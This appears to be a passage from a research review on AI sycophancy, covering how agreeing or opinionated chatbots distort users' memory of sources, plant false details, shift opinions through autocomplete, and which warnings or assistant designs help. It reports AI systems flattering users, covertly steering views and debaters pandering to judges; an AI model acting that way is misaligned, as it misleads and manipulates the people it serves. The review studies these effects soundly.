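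About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether they had come up with the idea on their own or with AI support, and answered the same question about the sentence itself. Guessing would be right half the time. The table shows estimates from the researchers' statistical model.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
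|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92% | 92% |
| Participant | AI | 64% | 80% |
| AI | Participant | 38% | 79% |
| AI | AI | 79% | 89% |

Argued agreement is most like the case where the participant had the idea and the AI wrote the sentence. In that case, participants misremembered the AI's sentence as their own one time in five. More often, 36% of the time, they misremembered their own idea as one they had reached with AI support. The wording of the question may have encouraged this second mistake, since the AI had helped with the solution by writing the sentence. When the AI had supplied the idea and participants had written the sentence, they claimed the idea as their own 62% of the time, much as Perfect and Stark would predict.

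Participants saw the sentences again but not the ideas, and 58% said that features such as tone or grammar sometimes helped them decide. Someone who used those features to judge the source of both the sentence and the idea would be right about the idea when both came from the same source and wrong when they didn't. This could explain part of the pattern even if memory isn't especially poor for mixed work.

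Zindulka and colleagues also estimated memory and guessing separately. Participants remembered the source of about 39% of the ideas and 62% of the sentences they recognised. When they had forgotten the source, they tended to guess that ideas were their own and sentences were the AI's. A month after a conversation, a user is likely to remember the gist of a reason rather than its wording, so the results for ideas may be the better guide.

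People had little sense of when they were wrong. When they had done everything themselves, they rated their confidence about the source of an idea at 85 out of 100. When only the idea or only the sentence had come from the AI, their confidence was about 80, and it was not significantly higher when they were right than when they were wrong.

In *Who—or What—Told You?*, Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) found even poorer memory when people only read the material. They asked 101 German speakers to imagine preparing for a pub quiz and showed them 84 trivia statements on mock-ups of six websites, three with AI-written content and three with human-written. In a surprise test shortly afterwards, participants recognised most of the statements. But when they had forgotten which website a statement came from, their estimated chance of remembering that it was an AI site was zero, compared with 12%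 for a human one. They hardly ever remembered which website it was either, so they may have ignored the sources. People preparing for a quiz have less reason to note who told them something than people deciding whether to accuse a colleague.

### False memories after agreement

An assistant can also add details to a user's account of events. In the office quarrel example, it added that the colleague had apparently accepted the praise without sharing it. The user might later remember hearing this from someone at the meeting.

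*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar study, in which 200 people watched a silent video of an armed robbery. Three of the four groups then answered 25 questions, five of them misleading. One group used an online form, another used a chatbot that only read out a script, and the third used a chatbot that the researchers had told to agree with participants' answers and reinforce them. One misleading question mentioned the place where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot. If someone answered yes, the third group's chatbot confirmed the answer, explained why the detail mattered to the investigation and praised their attention.

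The table shows the average share of the five false details that participants remembered as real. (The paper sometimes describes these figures as shares of participants.)

| Questioning after the video | Same session | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Agreeing chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The most useful comparison is between the two chatbots, because they asked the same misleading questions. Agreement and elaboration together added nearly ten percentage points (p = .04), but we can't tell how much each contributed. The gap between the agreeing chatbot and no questioning shrank from 26 points to 16 over the week, as people who hadn't been misled also made more mistakes.

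Chan and colleagues didn't ask participants where they got the false details. Some may have remembered that the chatbot had mentioned a car, and believed the chatbot because the researchers had introduced it as a police chatbot. The experiment shows that an agreeing chatbot can strengthen a false account, but not that people confused what it told them with what they saw.

Research with human interviewers provides better evidence of confusion. Rich and colleagues had witnesses make up answers about events they had never seen. A week later, witnesses whose interviewer had confirmed their answers with a phrase like "that's right!" included more of these inventions in their accounts than witnesses who had received a neutral response. This happened even in an experiment where the researchers warned witnesses, before they gave their accounts, that the interview had been misleading, so the witnesses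 weren't just deferring to the interviewer. They had known at the time that they were making up their answers, and confirmation apparently made it easier to forget that they had.

### Writing assistants that take a side

Some AI suggestions appear in the middle of the user's sentence, where they are especially hard to tell apart from the user's own thoughts. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided, and others had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had set up the assistant to argue for one side. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, people with the assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it, and significantly more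 likely to say afterwards that they shared its opinion.

In early trials by Jakesch and colleagues, when a writer argued strongly against the view the assistant was meant to promote, its suggestions switched to the writer's side. The researchers prevented this by inserting a hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. An ordinary assistant has no such instruction and might well continue the writer's own argument. The experiment wasn't designed to test how that affects people's opinions.

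Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this up in 2026 with two experiments, described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026). In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. On a five-point scale, those whose AI assistant favoured testing ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote unaided. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of its suggestions. Another group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing, and their opinions shifted less.

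The second experiment, with 1,097 people, covered the death penalty, voting by people with criminal convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had recorded participants' opinions weeks earlier. The opinions of people with a biased assistant shifted towards its side, while those of people without one didn't change. Most of those with the assistant denied that it had influenced their thinking, and about three-quarters called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

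Source confusion would explain why suggestions had more effect than a list, since a list is easy to remember as someone else's. But Williams-Ceci offers other explanations that fit equally well. People may have adjusted their opinions to match what they had written, inferred their opinions from it, or had one side's arguments more in mind. The experiments don't show which explanation is right. People might also deny being influenced because they didn't notice their opinion had changed, rather than because they mistook the AI's arguments for their own.

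Mor Naaman, who worked on both projects, told Science News that he now writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI, so he knows which ideas he started with. The user in the office quarrel could do the same, or reread the chat before complaining. The participants in Zindulka and colleagues' study had no such record to consult.

### What happens to vigilance when the source is forgotten

People can't be vigilant towards a source they have forgotten. They may also judge a reason more leniently if they remember it as their own. Participants in a study by Trouche and colleagues were more critical of their own arguments when they thought someone else had made them.

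This matters less when the user can check every step of an argument, because the argument is equally good whoever thought of it. But the user had to take largely on trust the assistant's claim that people seldom leave a co-author's name off slides by accident. If the user later remembers that claim as their own, it may seem to rest on years of working in offices, when it is really a generalisation of unknown origin.

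The user might also count one conversation as several confirmations. Suppose the assistant's agreement justifies doubling the odds that the colleague took credit unfairly. A user who starts at even odds should then be 67% sure. If they later remember the conversation as three independent pieces of support (a conclusion of their own, something they read and the assistant's opinion) and double the odds for each, they will reach 89%.

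Forgetting who had the original idea could have a similar effect. Participants in Zindulka and colleagues' study sometimes credited the AI with their own ideas. A user who made this mistake might believe the assistant had raised the suspicion unprompted, which would be much better evidence than the assistant repeating what the user had just typed.

The experiments show that within a week, people often lose track of which contributions were theirs and which were an AI's. None has tested whether people then scrutinise the AI's reasons less, or count one conversation as evidence more than once, so these last steps are inferences.

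### Is memory worse after agreement than after disagreement?

No published experiment seems to have compared how well people remember which reasons came from an AI when it agreed with them and when it disagreed. Zindulka and colleagues chose neutral topics, and Chan and colleagues did not include a chatbot that contradicted people. Rich and colleagues compared confirmation with a neutral response, not with disagreement. Zindulka and colleagues describe an experiment by Guo and colleagues in which a chatbot shared or opposed the user's position in a brainstorming task, but they report results only for the quality of the ideas and how far people felt the ideas were their own.

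The source-monitoring framework gives some reason to expect that people will be worse at remembering which reasons came from the AI when it agreed with them. A reason that supports the user's view resembles the user's own thoughts, while an unwelcome one may provoke irritation and objections that help the user identify its source later. Metzger and colleagues also cite research in which people who trusted others less monitored sources more strictly, and agreement tends to raise trust. But disagreement could also confuse people about the source, because they think harder about arguments they dislike, and working on someone else's idea can make it feel like their own. The evidence for that last effect comes from people who were improving ideas, though, and trying to refute an idea may leave a very different memory.

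A fair test would give the same reasons to people on both sides of a question, then ask them a week later where each reason came from, with some new reasons mixed in. The new reasons are needed because people may guess that any reason that suits them was theirs. If supporters claimed 40% of the assistant's reasons as their own, but also 35% of reasons they had never seen, most of the effect would be guessing rather than confusion about who said what in the conversation. Guessing would do much the same harm, since supporters would still be treating the assistant's reasons as their own.

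## Do warnings, experience or expertise protect users?

A warning has its best chance while the conversation is still going on, before users forget which reasons came from the assistant.

### A banner above the chat

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o. The researchers had told the chatbot to treat each user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. Some participants saw no label. The rest saw one of three banners, which stayed above the chat for all eight turns:

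- **AI label:** "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- **Sycophancy warning:** this called the chatbot an AI and added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- **Harm warning:** this repeated the sycophancy warning and added that such behaviour had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The table shows how each group's ratings differed from those of people who saw no label, in standard deviations.

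| Rating after the conversation | AI label | Sycophancy warning | Harm warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | Not significant | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | Not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | Not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | Not significant | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right | −0.05 (not significant) | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
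| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

The two explicit warnings made people more vigilant towards the source. They lowered both moral trust and trust in performance, which are roughly judgements of benevolence and competence. But people felt just as understood and cared for as without a warning, and their view of the conflict didn't reliably change. The AI label made no detectable difference to anything. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, recent legislative proposals on social uses of AI have focused on labels of this kind.

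The paper's title is more definite than its figures support. The researchers decided in advance to conclude that a label had no meaningful effect only if the 95% interval ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. Some results don't meet that standard. For feeling in the right, the intervals extend to improvements of 0.19 with the sycophancy warning and 0.20 with the harm warning. For willingness to repair the relationship, the interval for the sycophancy warning extends to 0.17. The contrast between perception and influence is also unclear. The explicit warnings lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 and the feeling of being in the right by nearly as much, 0.08 or 0.09, though only the change in perceived objectivity is statistically significant.

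Still, a large benefit seems unlikely. If ratings of being in the right had a standard deviation of 1.5 points on the seven-point scale, the biggest improvement within the intervals would be 0.3 points. In Cheng and colleagues' live conversations, people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot ended up about one point more sure that they were right than people who talked to a critical one. A warning that reduced this difference by 0.3 points would be useful, but most of the difference would remain.

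Everyone in the experiment talked to the same sycophantic chatbot, so we can't tell directly how much of its influence remained despite the warnings. We also don't know which participants had behaved badly, and a warning that made everybody doubt themselves would have misled those who hadn't. Participants saw the banner during only one conversation. People who see it every day might learn to apply it, or might stop reading it.

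### Why a warning might change so little

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warnings change what people think of a chatbot when they reflect on it, while sycophancy works by making people feel understood, validated and cared for. The warnings didn't change those feelings, which fits this explanation but doesn't show that the feelings influenced people.

Research on flattery by shops offers some support. Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta of HKUST, a university in Hong Kong, had 55 students read a blatantly flattering leaflet from an invented department store, according to the university. They measured the students' instant reactions to the store and their more considered opinions, then asked about the store again three days later. According to the abstract of their 2010 paper, which appears in the American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals*, people discounted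 compliments with an obvious ulterior motive, but their favourable first reaction persisted alongside the discounted opinion and had more influence on what followed. The first reaction may also withstand attack better, according to a summary quoted in Neuroscience Marketing's *Flattery Will Get You Somewhere*.

The parallel with AI isn't exact. Someone can warm to a shop that flatters them without believing the compliment. Also, Ibrahim and colleagues asked people for a considered judgement of their own behaviour, and Chan and Sengupta's participants managed to correct their considered judgements.

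Another proposed explanation is that people don't apply a general warning to themselves. They may agree that chatbots flatter users but think the chatbot is right in their own case. The wording of the sycophancy warning makes this easy, because readers who don't believe they are wrong have no reason to think it concerns them.

Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that a label may make people wrongly think they understand how the system works, which could lead them to rely on it more. They cite two studies for this, but in one of them, Puppart and Aru's experiment on AI literacy, students who learned about ChatGPT followed its advice less often.

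The warning may also have led people to ignore the chatbot's verdict, since they knew it would always take their side, but they may still have found its arguments convincing, as Mercier and Sperber would expect. The experiment can't test this because it didn't separate the effect of the chatbot's reasons from the effect of its affirmation.

### Inoculation and lessons about AI

*Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (Marvel and Ju, 2026) studied warnings in political discussions. Ibrahim and colleagues report that warning labels didn't reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI can cause in this study either. If so, the problem isn't confined to personal conflicts, where people have feelings and reputations to protect.

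Inoculation usually involves more than a label. William McGuire proposed in 1961 that people who encounter a weakened version of a misleading argument become better at resisting the full version, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease. Researchers have since used the idea successfully against misinformation. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) argues that experiencing an AI's failures should protect people better than hearing about them, but acknowledges that nobody has tested this for AI. A lesson on sycophancy could have people present each side of a quarrel to an assistant in turn and see whether it agrees with both. This would at least make it harder for them to believe that the problem affects only other users.

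General lessons about AI have had mixed results. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of school eight maths puzzles, each with a solution from ChatGPT. Four of the solutions were wrong. Beforehand, 19 students spent about four minutes reading a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it sensibly. The others read only a brief general description.

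| Solutions students accepted | After the lesson | After the brief description |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions | 63% | 81% |
| Wrong solutions | 49% | 56% |

The fall in the number of wrong solutions accepted could easily be due to chance, but the fall for right solutions was statistically significant (p = .025). The lesson seems to have made students more suspicious but no better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Without it, they accepted right solutions 25 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and with it only 14 points more often, though the groups were too small to compare these gaps reliably. Students who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong solutions but also rejected more right ones.

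Some of the errors were obvious. In one solution, ChatGPT concluded that an object weighed −200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students still accepted its answer. The students had no prior belief for ChatGPT to agree with, so this was ordinary over-reliance, not a response to sycophancy.

Puppart and Aru acknowledge that other brief interventions have worked. In one experiment, a short written warning that an AI performed worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. In another, people who read a five-minute text followed bad advice less often and also rejected good advice less often. Both experiments used simulated AI systems, and people may trust a real chatbot differently.

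A longer lesson had better results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15 who solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Two days before, some of the pupils had attended a two-hour workshop that explained why fluent answers can be wrong and had them practise judging and improving a chatbot's replies. The researchers suggested a question to ask the chatbot for each problem, but left important information out of half the questions.

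Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete questions, compared with 66.7% for the others. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. Their final answers were also modestly better. But Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable and left out 27 pupils who had attended the workshop but missed the test, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They also say that spotting sycophancy was outside the workshop's scope.

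In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) tested whether training in prompt writing helps users. Sixty people ranked items in survival problems, first alone and then with an AI assistant. Participants' mistakes carried over into the assistant's replies, which made both its advice and their final answers worse. They then received either general training or training focused on sycophancy, and tried again. After the training, the assistant copied participants' wrong rankings less often, but their mistakes still affected its advice.

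Training of this kind can help even if it doesn't make people better at judging replies. For example, a user who learns not to reveal their own answer will get advice that is less influenced by it, so they have less need to be vigilant.

### How users say they spot sycophancy

Some users have worked out their own ways to spot sycophancy. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, dating from the second half of 2025. Many users watched for stock praise, such as replies that opened with "Beautiful" or "Perfect". Others compared ChatGPT's answers with those of another chatbot, a search engine or a book, or noticed that it changed its position when they reworded a question.

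One user who relied on ChatGPT for help with a startup deliberately suggested bad business ideas and found that ChatGPT supported them all. This is a good test because it shows how often the assistant agrees with someone who is wrong. But the user must already know the ideas are bad, so the test is easiest to run on subjects where they least need help.

Users also described ways of getting franker answers. Some wrote standing instructions telling ChatGPT to challenge them, and others tried not to reveal the answer they hoped for. One suggested asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas rather than whether they were making you ill. In an experiment that supports a version of this advice, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues found in *Ask don't tell* that turning users' statements into questions reduced sycophancy more than telling a model not to be sycophantic.

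Another user had learned to skip the compliments and read only the content. This habit protects against affirmation but not against argued agreement. In our office quarrel, the assistant's four reasons contained no praise, so skipping compliments would not have helped.

We can't use the posts to estimate how often users miss sycophancy, because Noshin and colleagues found them by searching for 73 words related to it and so mostly collected posts from people who had noticed something. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites their study as evidence that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy, but posts chosen in this way can't show that. The users may also have been mistaken about what they noticed. One remembered the April release of GPT-4o as objective and the versions after May as overly agreeable, but OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it flattered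 people too much. The user may have meant a different version, but we can't check.

People who can describe a trick also don't always object when it is played on them. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people chose between pairs of AI-written texts, and the researchers sometimes secretly swapped their choice for the text they had rejected. Some participants could describe the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, but even they hadn't objected to most of the swaps they saw, and nine of them hadn't objected to any. Some may have noticed at the time and said nothing, while others may have worked it out only when the researchers asked. Someone who can explain how chatbots flatter people may likewise let the flattery pass during a conversation.

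### Are sophisticated users more exposed?

Maynard suggests that educated and able users may be more vulnerable to AI than others, an idea he calls the "intelligent user trap" and presents as speculation. He argues that sophisticated users tend to use AI more, so they have more chances to be misled, though he accepts that they may also learn more from the experience. He adds that they may integrate it so closely into their work that its output starts to feel like part of their own thinking. They may also be so confident of noticing mistakes that they check less carefully or look for the wrong kind. An expert programmer might catch every invented function name but not notice that the assistant had influenced which solutions they considered.

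There is a little evidence of such overconfidence. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports a study in which people using ChatGPT overestimated how well they had done, and those who knew more about AI overestimated by more. But people can overestimate their score without being more likely to accept a wrong answer.

Maynard also argues that able people are better at justifying what they believe, including beliefs they picked up from an AI. He relies on work by Dan Kahan and colleagues, who found in 2012 that people with more scientific knowledge and better numeracy were more politically polarised about the risks of climate change. In an experiment published in 2017, they asked people what a table of figures showed. More numerate people were better at reading the table when it was about a skin cream. When it was about gun control, their skill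 helped them mainly if the correct answer suited their politics, so the most numerate participants were also the most divided.

Later evidence has not consistently supported this. In 2023, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand reported no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample. The 2012 result also has other possible explanations. People who know more about a disputed subject have usually heard more of their own side's arguments, so they could end up further apart without reasoning any worse.

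Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak reviewed research on myside bias in 2013 and concluded that it has very little to do with intelligence. If they are right, clever users are about as likely as anyone else to favour arguments for their own side. Intelligence would then be poor protection, but it wouldn't make users more vulnerable, as Maynard speculates it might. Taber and Lodge's results come closer to supporting him, since the participants who knew most about politics scrutinised the two sides most unequally. But those participants were judging political arguments written by people, and no published experiment seems to have compared experts with novices when an AI gives them bad reasons for something they already believe.

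### What knowledge can protect against

There is a good case that experience and expertise do protect users, because coherence checking should catch more when the listener knows more. If the user in the office quarrel were a manager who had dealt with dozens of complaints about stolen credit, they might read that people seldom leave a co-author's name off slides by accident and remember several who did. The claim would then conflict with the manager's own experience, giving them a reason to question it even though it supports their suspicion. Similarly, an experienced programmer would have had a better chance than the novices in Bo and colleagues' study of noticing what the chatbot had failed to correct.

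Maynard concedes that expertise in a subject may protect people. This is compatible with his speculation if experts catch factual errors but overlook subtler influences, such as how an assistant frames a problem. Catching factual errors is still a large benefit. An assistant that omits facts is also less dangerous to people who already know those facts, provided they think of them.

People don't necessarily need expertise to judge what an AI tells them. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026) gave each of 99 Polish students one of three AI-written conversations about exercise and mental health. One was accurate. Another contained plausible but unsupported claims, such as that exercise "detoxifies the brain". The third described invented processes, including magnetic fields from muscles that realign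 nerve pathways. Students rated the accurate conversation 5.30 out of 7 for credibility, the plausible one 3.73 and the invented one 3.36. They could clearly tell good information from bad, but their ratings of the two bad conversations did not differ significantly.

Before reading, the students had also answered questions about intellectual humility, meaning how far they recognised that their views on health might be wrong. Humbler students rated both the plausible conversation (a correlation of −.39) and the invented one (−.46) as less credible, but humility had almost no relationship with ratings of the accurate one (−.04). Rządeczka and colleagues conclude that humility filters out pseudoscience without making people sceptical of everything. This would be what users need, and better than what Puppart and Aru's lesson achieved.

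The evidence for such a selective filter is thin. Only 33 students read each conversation, and correlations from groups this small are imprecise. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the correlation for the accurate conversation doesn't differ significantly from those for the plausible (p ≈ .15) and invented (p ≈ .07) conversations. Students who know more science might also be both more willing to admit what they don't know and better at spotting nonsense. And the students were judging someone else's conversation, so the AI wasn't agreeing with them.

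Knowing about AI may also help. Puppart and Aru cite research in which people who knew more about AI were less likely to follow bad advice or ignore good advice. They also cite a study in which clinicians who called themselves "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times as likely as the most familiar to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation. These are only correlations, and matching an AI's recommendation isn't always a mistake. On sycophancy, Chandra and colleagues' simulated users went wrong much less often when they knew how the assistant chose its replies, though still more often than with an impartial assistant.

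The evidence on everyday experience with chatbots is weaker. Kaur's thesis, *The Impact of ChatGPT on Reliance on AI Advice*, reports two studies suggesting that people who have used ChatGPT rely on AI advice more appropriately. Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that a chatbot brought weekly AI users closer together than it did other people points the same way. Cheng and colleagues found that the effects of sycophantic replies persisted after they controlled for people's familiarity with AI. Differences in familiarity therefore don't explain the effects, but experienced users may still have been affected less than others.

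People learn most from experience when they find out that they were wrong, as a programmer does when a program crashes. The manager has seen how earlier complaints turned out and so knows something about how names go missing from slides, but can't tell from that what this colleague intended.

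## Which assistant behaviours make users check more?

Knowledge and experience take years to build, so researchers have also tried changing what the assistant does. They have measured whether users trust the assistant less, check its reasons more, catch more of its errors, or end up with more accurate beliefs. These outcomes are easy to confuse, but one doesn't guarantee the next. In the office quarrel, the user could catch the error about names on slides and still be wrong about the colleague. Accurate beliefs matter most, but experiments can measure them only on questions with known answers.

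### Answering the question without the opinion

One approach tries to make the assistant's agreement more informative without relying on the user to be vigilant. If the assistant assesses the question before considering the user's opinion, its answer can't simply follow that opinion.

Dubois and colleagues wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable matters, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each into ten statements, from flat assertions to "I am convinced that...". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to every version, and two language models scored the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 15. Replies to questions showed almost no sycophancy, while replies to statements showed more, especially when the user sounded certain.

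In the researchers' rewording method, the models restated each statement as a question, without words like "I", and then answered the question. This reduced sycophancy more than a plain instruction not to be sycophantic. It worked even better when a separate model did the rewording, so that the answering model did not receive the original wording. But no users took part, and because the questions had no right answers, we can't tell whether the replies became more accurate. There was also little sycophancy to remove, as the median score was only 1.

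Rewriting removes an opinion the user states, but not one built into the question or the user's account of the facts. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) found leading questions in about 23% of the messages in which people asked chatbots about medical treatments. The user in the office quarrel asked whether the suspicion was fair, but only after giving a one-sided account of the meeting.

Ignoring what users say also has a drawback, because what they say is often good evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes removing a tiny set of weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that supported sycophancy in openly available models. The models became less sycophantic and kept most of their other abilities, but they also responded less to corrections from reliable sources. Rewriting the user's message avoids this damage to the model, but Dubois and colleagues warn that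 it could subtly change what the user meant or deny people reassurance when they need it.

### Arguing against the user

An assistant that presents the strongest evidence against a user's view creates a conflict that prompts the user to check for coherence. In the 2-4-6 task, number triples that contradicted people's guesses about the rule had this effect, though random triples helped more people find the rule.

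Evidence seems to matter more than the attempt to persuade. In *Just the facts*, the AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories about as well when it only supplied relevant facts and counterarguments as when researchers told it to persuade. Warning participants that the AI would try to change their minds didn't detectably weaken the effect either. The AI did much worse only when it had to persuade people without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. An assistant could therefore probably announce that it is about to argue the other side without becoming much less persuasive.

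People's beliefs can become more accurate in this way without their getting better at checking. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with an AI made people believe misinformation less but gave them no lasting skill at recognising it. But some explanations can improve people's skills. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) studied 628 people using an AI that explained how its choice differed from the one a person would probably make. Compared with explanations that only justified the AI's choice, these made people better at deciding on their own, and their decisions with the AI were no less accurate. In the office quarrel, the assistant could explain why someone in the user's position would suspect theft and where that reasoning might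 go wrong.

An assistant that objects to everything would be as poor a guide as one that agrees with everything. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical, judged whether claims about the disease were true. In some sessions, one GPT-4o adviser argued for a randomly assigned answer, which could be the participant's own or the opposite one. In others, two argued against each other. The table shows how often people finished with the right answer. The last row is calculated from the published figures.

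| AI advisers | People who were right at first | People who were wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| One, supporting the person's answer | 90% | 19% |
| One, opposing the person's answer | 49% | 75% |
| Two, on opposite sides | 85% | 45% |

The opposing adviser corrected three quarters of the wrong answers but also talked people out of half of their right ones. Most initial answers were right, so overall accuracy fell from 63% to 59%. An assistant that gave only true evidence against the user's answer should do less damage, since this adviser often had to defend false claims. It could still mislead people if it presented the best objection without saying that the rest of the evidence supported their answer.

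The first row comes close to testing argued agreement. When an AI gave reasons for a wrong answer that people already held, four in five kept that answer, compared with 55% after hearing both sides. We don't know how many would have kept it without an adviser.

Opposition can also put users off, as it did with Naveed and Fain's objective version. People who play devil's advocate can put others off too. According to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), they also often struggle to argue for things they don't believe, which weakens their objections. The paper describes earlier work in which an AI in this role led groups to examine information more carefully and, under the right conditions, make better predictions about risk.

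### Hearing both sides

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Two AIs argue for opposite answers and a human judge picks one. A user who already favours one answer therefore has to weigh the case against it, which an agreeable assistant would not make.

In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. Debate had a large advantage among people with mainstream views, whose final accuracy was 71.1% after debates and 55.9% after hearing one adviser. Among sceptics, the figures were 69.0% and 64.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Debate also kept people's confidence closer to their accuracy. The researchers analysed 896 sessions, but these came from only 68 people, so the evidence is weaker than if each session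 had involved a different person.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), each person judged only one exchange. The claims covered ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, and Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the arguments. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = .028) but stayed roughly the same with a single adviser (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

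That rise probably overstates the benefit. With two possible answers, guessing is right half the time, and the debate group happened to start well below that, so even changing answers at random would have raised its score. Final accuracy was about nine points higher with debate than with the single adviser, but a rough calculation suggests this difference could easily be chance (p ≈ .25). The results favoured debate in both experiments, which is more reassuring.

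People who were more confident after a debate were more likely to be right. In a pooled sample, 61% of people chose the right answer, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Combining several people's answers, with more weight for the confident ones, gave 65% accuracy. Letting people discuss the debate together did not help.

Carro and colleagues review earlier experiments in which debate helped when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge, but did not consistently help when they had no such advantage. In the office quarrel, two AI debaters would know only what the user had typed. One might usefully suggest that the manager had asked for a few slides at an hour's notice, but neither could tell the user whether that had happened.

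The debaters also need assigned sides. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used AI judges and found that models allowed to choose a side tended to argue for whichever one the judge was likely to favour. When debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker had an advantage. Debate also takes time. Rahman and colleagues' sessions averaged about 11 minutes per claim, which few people would spend on an everyday question.

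### Asking questions instead of giving answers

An assistant can leave the conclusion to the user and ask whether it follows from the reasons. *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) tested this with about 200 people, who judged whether statements were logically valid. One group received no help, a second received the AI's verdict and an explanation, and a third received the explanation reworded as a question. The third group was better than the other two at recognising flawed statements.

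According to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, the questions also made people want to verify information with other sources, though they may not have done so. Catching more flaws is still an improvement, as long as people didn't do it by becoming more likely to reject sound statements too.

This method relies on people's ability to spot bad logic. The assistant might ask, "Does the missing name show that your colleague meant to take the credit?" The user could see that it doesn't without knowing anything more about the meeting. But the question wouldn't help them find out whether people often leave names off by accident.

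Which question the assistant asks also matters. If it asked what else the colleague had taken credit for, the user would produce more reasons for their own side, and people are lenient with reasons they produce themselves. The user might also not remember later that the assistant had steered them. An agreeable assistant could therefore ask many questions without making users more careful, though no published experiment seems to have tested this.

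Others have kept the AI's answer and added short critiques or alternatives, known as provocations. *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations* (2026) reports that in earlier work these led people to examine AI output more closely and reflect more on their own thinking. This is evidence that provocations make people check more, but it doesn't show that people reach better conclusions.

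### Thinking first and asking later

If people settle on an answer before they see the AI's, they have something of their own to compare it with. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021, along with other "cognitive forcing" methods that discourage people from accepting advice quickly. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions than when the AI only provided explanations, but they gave the most effective designs the worst ratings.

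Later results have been mixed. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forms of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, especially among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

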